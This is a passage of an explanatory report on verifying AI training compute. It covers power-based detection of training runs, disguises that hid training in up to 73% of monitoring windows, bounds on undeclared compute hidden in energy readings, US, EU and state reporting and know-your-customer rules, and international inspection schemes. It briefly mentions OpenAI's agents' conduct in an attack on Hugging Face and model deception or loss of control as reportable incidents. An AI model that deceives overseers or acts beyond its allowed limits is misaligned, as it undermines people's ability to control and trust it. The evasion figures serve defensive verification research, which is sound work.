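A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day. The team also designed a test that combines the evidence from successive windows. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, it raised three false alarms.

The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still detected 87% of those runs within a day. In small-scale experiments, the strongest disguises required 93 to 267% more compute to train a model to the same quality.

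The detector searches for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, which correspond to steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Some large runs may be slower. The estimate of 6.2 seconds per step for Meta's Llama, mentioned earlier, would put the main rhythm at 0.16 cycles per second, below this range. The verifier can extend the search to slower rhythms, but this requires longer frames.

### Choosing where to measure

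| Method | Equipment | Who controls the readings | Result without special disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Software on each machine | The operator, unless the hardware prevents tampering | At least 99% correct on unfamiliar GPU models |
| Current probe | An instrument on each monitored chip's cables | The verifier | 97% correct on unfamiliar AI models |
| Facility meter | One meter on the power supply | The verifier | At least 96% of training runs detected, in simulation |

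The methods' practical differences are easier to compare than their accuracy, because the percentages come from different tests. Telemetry is cheap and covers every chip without new equipment, but it comes from the operator's own machines. A probe gives the verifier independent readings, but someone has to install and guard it inside the data center. A facility meter is easier to install and protect, but it measures only a blurred total for the whole building. It can't show which chips are training, and a larger job could hide a small run.

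A verifier could combine the methods. The chips' combined reported power has to be consistent with the total at the facility meter, so an operator that falsified its telemetry would also have to make the two agree. Probes on a random sample of chips could provide a further check.

### Measuring the amount of work

Some rules allow training up to a certain amount of compute. To enforce them, a verifier needs to know how large a job was as well as what kind of job it was. Power seems a natural measure, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how far it goes. They chose a meter outside the chip because tamper-proof telemetry doesn't yet exist. Their starting point is this equation:

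P = rF + P₀

P is the power in watts, r is the energy per operation in joules, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. Suppose the verifier somehow knows P₀ and finds that a chip used one megajoule (10⁶ joules) for its operations. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (10⁻¹² joules).

- At 1 picojoule per operation: 10⁶ ÷ 10⁻¹² = 10¹⁸ operations
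- At 0.5 picojoules per operation: 10⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 10⁻¹²) = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The meter reading is the same in both cases, so the verifier needs to know r. On an A100, the team measured values of r from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a 25-fold range. Most of that range comes from the number format, which changed r by a factor of 13.5 between 8-bit and 32-bit numbers. The particular numbers being multiplied changed r by a factor of almost two, because transistors use energy when they switch and multiplying zeros causes little switching. The chip's voltage probably adds another factor of about 1.5, but the team could not measure it.

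If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10–2.19 picojoules. Even then, the declared work could have used only half the energy the verifier has to allow for, and undeclared work could have used the rest.

The team calculated how much undeclared work could fit into this gap. It expressed the result as a share of the chip's capacity, meaning the most operations the chip could do in the declared number format during the whole period. The undeclared work has to satisfy two conditions at once:

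- Energy: undeclared share ≤ h × (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_u + overhead allowance
- Time: undeclared share ≤ (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation. The lowest energy per undeclared operation is r_u, measured at 0.51 picojoules. The uncertainty about P₀ adds an allowance of about 0.26. The factor γ is 2, because an A100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

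More declared work leaves more uncertainty about energy but less free time. The two conditions meet when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

- Energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16
- Time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

At worst, then, an operator could declare that the chip was busy less than half the time, and the energy reading alone would not rule out 1.16 times as many undeclared operations as the chip could perform in the declared 16-bit format over the entire period.

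The 1.16 figure is an upper bound and probably higher than anyone could reach, because it assumes the extreme value for every uncertain quantity at once. At the speeds the team achieved, it falls to 0.91. In a direct test, the team added undeclared work worth 0.41 of capacity without making the energy total look suspicious. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41, which is already large, and 1.16.

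The ceiling falls if the verifier knows more. In the following table, each row also assumes everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work uses, from repeating it on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
| Undeclared operations use at least as much energy as those measured in a real language model | 0.071 |
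| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed while it did the declared work, because clock speed and voltage change together. No outside method can provide this yet, and without it the ceiling stays at about 1. The third row is an assumption about what an operator would want to hide, based on two versions of one part of a language model. So 0.059 might be possible under strict conditions, but no verifier could achieve it today.

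Even 5.9% is a lot of compute at the largest sites. At their peak rate, Abilene's chips could do about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. If the A100 result applied to all of them, which nobody has shown, the undeclared share could reach about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. At a site with 10,000 H100e, the same share would be about 10²⁵ FLOP.

With current methods, a ban on training at a site is easier to check by measurement than a limit on how much training takes place there. Under a ban, the rhythm of a large training run is evidence of a violation. If the site is allowed to train small models, the meter will also pick up their rhythms, so the verifier has to estimate the size of each run from the energy it uses.

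### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used very little hardware. Both studies with a current probe tested a single H200, and the energy measurements come only from A100s. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also used a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari tested nine GPU models, but never more than eight GPUs at once. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands or more. All nine were Nvidia models. Google's TPUs, which made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, might produce different signals.

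The results for a facility meter come entirely from synthetic data. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but the team designed the inference part itself and has not compared it with a real service. If real inference is more regular than in the simulation, the meter will raise more false alarms. Some data centers may also install equipment to smooth large power swings, which can cause trouble for the grid. The verifier would then have to put its meter between that equipment and the chips.

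Other work can look like training too. Servers that only process prompts and jobs that process large batches of text overnight may also have a regular cycle. On the A100, the chip's power control caused swings at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, which is within the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments.

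An observer could also mistake training for inference. In reinforcement learning, a site that only generates answers used to train a model at another site would probably look like an inference service.

Kimpson's monitor also flagged a run that went through every step of training but discarded the updates, so it never improved a model. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and which may have an innocent explanation.

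## What governments require owners and providers to report

The European Union and California require companies that train frontier models to give authorities information about the models, but not to name the data centers they used. European energy rules require data centers to be registered, but not the jobs that run in them. No general US law requires cloud providers to check who their customers are. The US government came closest to collecting all this information under an executive order that lasted from October 2023 to January 2025.

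### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers and from holders of large computing clusters. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to describe how they protected the run and the trained model's parameters from theft, and give the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

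The order set the cluster threshold by peak speed but didn't name a number format, which makes a large difference for the H100:

- With 8-bit numbers: 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s
- With 16-bit numbers: 10²⁰ ÷ (0.989 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The owner of 75,000 H100s could therefore have argued that it did or did not have to report. Counting 8-bit speed with sparsity, as Nvidia's data sheet does, would have lowered the threshold to about 25,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) that excluded sparsity but still did not specify a number format.

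The two thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40% utilization, needs 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Such a cluster is also hard to hide. Reaching the threshold with 8-bit numbers would take about 20,000 B200s, the chips used in Abilene, and about 42 megawatts of IT power, well above the 10 megawatts at which sites start to become noticeable from above.

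BIS also changed which clusters would count. The order covered machines in a single data center connected at more than 100 Gbit/s. BIS dropped the single-site condition and raised the speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, so a cluster spread over several buildings would count if its links were fast enough. Two clusters each just below the computing-capacity threshold, with a slow link between them, would not count, even if a developer used DiLoCo to train one model on both. But the developer would still have had to report the training run if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

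Companies would have reported every quarter and listed their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

The government would not automatically have learned where a model was trained. In a case like Abilene, OpenAI would have reported the training run, and Oracle, as owner of the chips, would have reported the cluster. The order did not explicitly require either company to connect the two. BIS listed only topics about models for its questions, although it could have added others. An official with both reports could have made a good guess if the developer used only one large site, but most frontier developers use several.

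### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. According to the vendor Precision Federal, the parts that ended included the duty to report under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. BIS had not finalized its reporting rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in a version based on a November 2024 copy.

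On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. It treated the answers as confidential, so the public never learned what they contained. The power to run such surveys comes from the Defense Production Act, not Biden's order, so another administration could in principle use it again.

Trump's June 2026 Executive Order 14409 focuses on security. It directs agencies to work with companies and to assess how advanced models might be used in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

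### Rules about the model and its developer

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold than Biden's order. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. The whole Abilene campus, training one model at 40% utilization, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half hours, so a developer that waited until then to start counting the two weeks could finish a much larger run before the notice was due. But a developer planning a run that large knows in advance that it will pass the threshold, so its two weeks start earlier.

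The notification must show that the model meets the threshold. Developers must also keep documentation that includes training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They apply to models offered in the EU wherever they were trained, so the Commission can learn about a training run in Texas. The Act does not list the training location among the required information, though the Commission can request more than the standard documentation.

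California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require them to state how much compute they used or where, so the state can infer only that a covered model took more than 10²⁶ operations.

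Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Such reports could reveal conduct that compute records don't show, like that of OpenAI's agents during the attack on Hugging Face. But it is unclear whether that attack would have met the law's definition. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only under narrow conditions.

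New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses similar thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement about their identity and ownership with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The statement doesn't cover which company's chips a developer uses or where they are. Illinois has also adopted a law on frontier developers, SB 315. Laws of this type deal with safety practices, so it probably doesn't require developers to disclose where they train models either.

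### Rules about the site

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report every year. A European database collects each site's name, owner, operator and municipality, along with its power capacity, energy use, water use and other figures. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to cover a site with only about 500 H100s, at about a kilowatt per chip, which is far fewer than outsiders could detect from above. An authority could find sites that had failed to report by comparing the database with electricity records. But the database doesn't distinguish AI chips from other hardware, or show who rents them or whether they are used to train models. Figures for individual sites are confidential and the Commission publishes only totals, so the database is of little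 use to researchers like those at Epoch AI.

The United States, which has far more AI compute than Europe, has no equivalent national register. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. It dropped the survey after miners sued. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centers in a few regions.

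Some states collect information when a site applies for a grid connection. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that want 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and provide information about their backup generators. Disclosing similar requests helps grid planners identify a project that a developer has proposed in several places at once. Like the air permits discussed earlier, this information covers a building's power supply but not how its computers are used.

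### Rules about the customer and the workload

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for American cloud providers. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own definition, Biden's executive order treated a model as having that potential if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second.

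A report of this kind would have named the customer, confirmed that a training run existed, and shown which provider supplied the chips, but the order did not require it to identify the site. The proposal did not cover American customers, although a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone to some extent.

The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would have spared providers from investigating work they normally can't see, but it would also have replaced an independent check with more self-reporting. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed measures would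 be ineffective.

BIS has apparently neither adopted nor formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The identity checks rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation of Biden's order left in place. But the reports on training runs rested on Biden's order, so BIS would need another legal basis to require them.

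California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to record the identity and purpose of any customer buying enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the later SB 53 does not include this requirement.

The federal rule on remote access from November 2026 is meant to keep compute from companies based in China and certain other countries, and it requires some customer checks. Chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center serves such companies, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Two provisions depend on what the compute is used for. A license is also required when remote access is used to train or supply models for the restricted companies.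 The exception for commercial recommendation systems applies only to those who report their use of it to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

| Rule | What it reveals | Status in December 2026 | Does an authority learn where a model was trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Model, developer, site | Revoked in January 2025 | Not directly |
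| US cloud KYC proposal | Foreign customer, large training runs | Proposed in January 2024, not adopted | Only which provider supplied the chips |
| EU AI Act | Model, developer | In force | Only if the Commission asks |
| California SB 53 | Model, developer, incidents | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Model, developer, incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Adopted | Probably not |
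| EU energy reporting | Site | In force | No |
| US energy reporting | Some sites | Pilot surveys and state rules | No |
| US remote access rule | Restricted customers of data centers, some workloads | In force as an interim rule | Possibly, in a license application |

The US entries in this table could change soon. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and data centers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form this will take and that states may act faster than Congress.

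### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme that would cover only the largest customers, both domestic and foreign. They suggested a starting threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which they valued at about $50 million. A provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identities of everyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the compute was for, and monitor for use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

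The government would define high-risk profiles, and providers would have to report customers who matched them, such as one with unclear funding or one that asked for far more compute than current frontier models needed. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

For customers that buy compute gradually, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer using 100,000 H100e at 40% utilization would trigger the second warning after nearly 12 days and reach the threshold three days later. A provider could hardly trace the owners of a complicated company in those three days, so it would have to do most of that work before the customer got the chips. Egan and Heim considered this realistic because customers on this scale usually negotiate with a sales team.

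The threshold would also cover some developers whose final training run was well below it. Egan and Heim noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final run, because of experiments and repeated attempts. A customer could therefore pass 10²⁶ FLOP while developing a model whose final run used a quarter of that.

Providers make attractive intermediaries for three reasons. A small number of companies own most AI compute, so a regulator has few to supervise. Providers already keep billing records. And they can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip once a company has exported it. Heim and colleagues compared providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. They also thought providers could make regulators less dependent on developers' own reports.

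Experience with banks suggests that a legal duty to report isn't enough without enforcement. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, splitting deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a similar scheme for compute to cost much less because it would cover far fewer customers.

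They hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to disclose their owners would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a compute provider would have to do more itself to find out who owns its customers.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers entrust providers with unreleased models and confidential data, and many would object if the provider inspected this material for the government. Egan and Heim reply that the scheme requires only the customer's identity, the type and number of chips used, and the hours of use, and that the provider already has most of this information.

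This works well for establishing who a customer is and how much compute they use, but less well for establishing what they use it for. Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider may struggle to verify what a customer claims to be doing. The measurement methods described in the previous section could help, but they would also reveal more about the customer's work.

A chip count alone can be a trade secret, since a rival would learn a lot from knowing that a developer had reserved ten times as many chips as for its last model. The provider, which may itself be a rival, already has this information, so the new risk comes from passing it to the government or to other providers. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that the reports it wanted would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store them.

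Egan and Heim suggested that providers compare customers using private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. This would not solve the antitrust problem by itself, but they saw some hope in the US antitrust authorities' earlier statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats.

Providers may also hesitate to report suspicions without legal protection. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, said the bill would give American companies the legal clarity to report them, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reporting under the bill would be voluntary, so a regulator couldn't treat a provider's silence as evidence that nothing was wrong.

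### Moving to another provider

If only American providers had to check their customers, those who wanted to avoid scrutiny could use foreign providers. In 2021, commenters on an early version of the cloud proposal warned that foreign customers might switch to companies based abroad. Egan and Heim accepted that this could weaken the American lead in compute over time. They recommended an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989. The task force sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Customers from those countries then face extra checks.

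No such body exists for compute, but the risk that the largest customers would move abroad is limited. About 72% of AI compute is in the United States, so few foreign providers could supply 100,000 chips on one network. Most of those providers would also depend on American chips. The remote access rule shows that the US government is willing to set conditions on who uses exported chips, and it could require frontier KYC checks in the same way. American leverage would shrink if China began exporting large numbers of competitive chips, or if other governments refused to let American rules govern data centers on their territory.

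Smaller customers can move more easily. A scheme with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to cover many more providers than one with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the additional providers have less money for compliance.

### Developers that own their chips

Extending a KYC scheme to developers that train on their own chips would leave them checking themselves. Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape the rules by classifying its work as internal, but closing that loophole would still leave nobody outside the company to do the checking. Egan and Heim thought the government would probably need a new executive order to cover these companies, because the 2021 order is about cloud accounts.

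For in-house compute, a cluster register like the one in Biden's order is more useful. It would cover anyone who possesses the chips, whether or not they have customers, and an authority could compare the entries with chip sales, permits and electricity use. The register wouldn't show what ran on the chips, so the authority would need an inspector or a meter at the site to check that. Egan and Heim also suggested financial rewards for whistleblowers, since employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company is breaking the rules.

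### How compute thresholds age

In September 2024 BIS believed that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was above "all or virtually all models in use", but Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 took about five times that many. Each of the five largest sites now has at least 15 times the computing power of the order's cluster threshold, counted with 8-bit numbers. At $1.50 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization costs about $53 million. As chips get cheaper and faster, a fixed threshold covers more companies that are not at the frontier.

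Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because developers need less compute for the same result and dangerous models can slip below the line. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. If that rate has continued:

compute needed now = compute needed then × ½^(months passed ÷ 8)

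A model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train when Biden issued his order in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP now, about 37 months later. That much compute costs around $2 million and is below even the EU's threshold. The estimate ranges from 6 × 10²³ FLOP if training efficiency has improved quickly to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it has improved slowly. It is based on how well models predict text, so it may not hold for a particular dangerous skill.

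Training compute totals also exclude computing done after training, even though a developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Egan and Heim limited their scheme to development and left inference for later work.

Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024) criticized BIS's reliance on compute thresholds. Egan and Heim responded to such criticism by proposing regular reviews of the threshold, which they thought might have to fall as algorithms improved or rise if society became better at handling the risks. Some laws allow for such updates. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. In California, a state agency will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only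 if the legislature adopts them.

Regular reviews work only if the government has decided what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to keep covering only the frontier has to rise with the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year. One meant to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability has to fall nearly threefold a year if the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months. After two years, the first threshold would be 25 times today's and the second one-eighth of it, a 200-fold difference. A KYC scheme for a few large customers suits the first purpose, but a scheme for the second would soon have to check thousands of ordinary customers, with costs and privacy problems much closer to those of banking.

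## What checking a limit on compute between states would take

Any limit on compute between states would depend on checks that both sides accept in advance, because a government cannot search another government's offices or fine it for a false report, as a regulator can with a company. The United States and China have announced no such limit, although calls to slow AI development grew in 2026.

### What the calls for pacing have led to

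The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

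*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Its writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay in a stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A government trying to check whether a rival state had paused training would not have even that assurance.

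Anthropic let the nonprofit METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the published report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised. On December 3, companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

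The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

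Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed at a summit in Shenzhen that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the summit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But he also said he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

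### Three tasks for enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks:

- Keep known chips within the rules, so that no declared site does forbidden work.
- Keep new chips under supervision, so that every chip goes from the factory to a declared site.
- Find the chips that nobody declared.

They compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, and found that most of the attention goes to known chips.

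Governments have a last resort for chips at known sites and for new chips, but nothing comparable for chips in unknown places. If inspectors can't establish what a declared site is being used for, the authorities can cut its power. If governments can't track new chips, they can stop production, because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

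Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit falls. With a lower limit, a smaller hidden site is enough to break the agreement, though known chips are no harder to watch. Smaller sites are harder to recognize from outside, and there are many more buildings to check. Pilz and Heim's 2023 study estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about that much power.

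If supervision of new chips works, governments need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards. A country could try to build a secret chip factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what would happen after someone found a violation.

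### Shavit's proposal: evidence stored on the chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training runs through the chips themselves. The title refers to a language model from DeepMind. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model held in the chip's memory. It stores a fingerprint of the copy where inspectors can find it.
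2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each fingerprint, the operator has to produce a transcript of a run that would have led to it. The inspectors test the transcript by repeating parts of the run.

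The moments have to be random because an operator could otherwise load a harmless model just before each copy. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, since a single chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula comes to:

inspections per year = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − share × q)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, share is the fraction of the operator's chips that take part in it, and q is the chance that a participating chip stored a fingerprint in the past 30 days. At one copy every ten days, q is about 95%.

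Shavit calculates that a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 314 H100s for a year. If the operator has 100,000 H100s, the share is 0.314%:

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) ≈ 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance

A shorter run needs more chips for less time, which hardly changes the odds of detection. The guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit, because fingerprints from the first half of such a run don't yet prove a violation.

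Shavit also estimated the effort for the whole world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The number of inspections depends on the world's total compute divided by the limit, so the estimate has to be updated as total compute grows. Shavit assumed a total equivalent to 30 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if the stock tripled again in 2026, it is now about twice what he assumed. Inspections would then require about 460 inspectors for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, 4,600 for 10²⁴ and five for 10²⁷. A lower limit therefore also makes supervising known chips more expensive, as Koopmanschap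 and Barten acknowledge.

Shavit acknowledged gaps in his own proposal. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. The chip's built-in software also could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### A declared site under inspection

Two later reports develop these ideas into fuller schemes. Suppose a country has accepted a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run and declares a site with 100,000 H100s.

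Inspectors would start by counting the chips, comparing their serial numbers with the maker's records, and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could begin these inspections immediately if the host country let the inspectors in.

The operator then declares what every chip has been doing, and the inspectors check whether enough unexplained time remains for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, the calculation is:

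- Chip-hours at the site: 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million
- Chip-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization: 10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 3.5 million
- Share of the total: 3.5 ÷ 216 ≈ 1.6%

The inspectors therefore have to confirm more than 98% of the declared work. Power sensors can't do this alone. Even under the best conditions in the A100 experiments described earlier, undeclared work worth about 6% of a chip's capacity could escape notice, enough here for several forbidden runs. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to check, because the site couldn't complete such a run in 90 days even if it did nothing else.

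Network monitors could provide more detail. Both governments would first examine these devices, which copy the data passing between chips so that a protected computer can compare it with the declared job. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the analysis as an open problem. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only what its operator claimed.

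A simpler option is to limit the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' requests, because sending text uses little data, but the groups could not easily train a large model together.

Suppose each group has an outside link of 100 megabits per second, enough for about three million pieces of text a second at four bytes each. Sending the gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters over this link would take almost four and a half hours, or less than two minutes with the compression used for Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet. So the inspectors would have to set the limit close to what the site's service needs.

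Finally, the inspectors repeat a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. Repeating everything would require as much computing as the original work. If 1.6% of the declared chip-hours were false and repeating a false one always exposed it, a sample of about 140 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

But a repeat doesn't always expose a false declaration. Small differences between machines can change the result slightly even when the declaration is true, so inspectors have to allow some deviation, and an operator might design false data or code to stay within it. The repeat also needs a data center that both governments trust with the operator's models and data, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

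### Six layers and their readiness

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, arranges these methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network monitors, and sensors combined with repeated work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that a weakness in one doesn't defeat the scheme.

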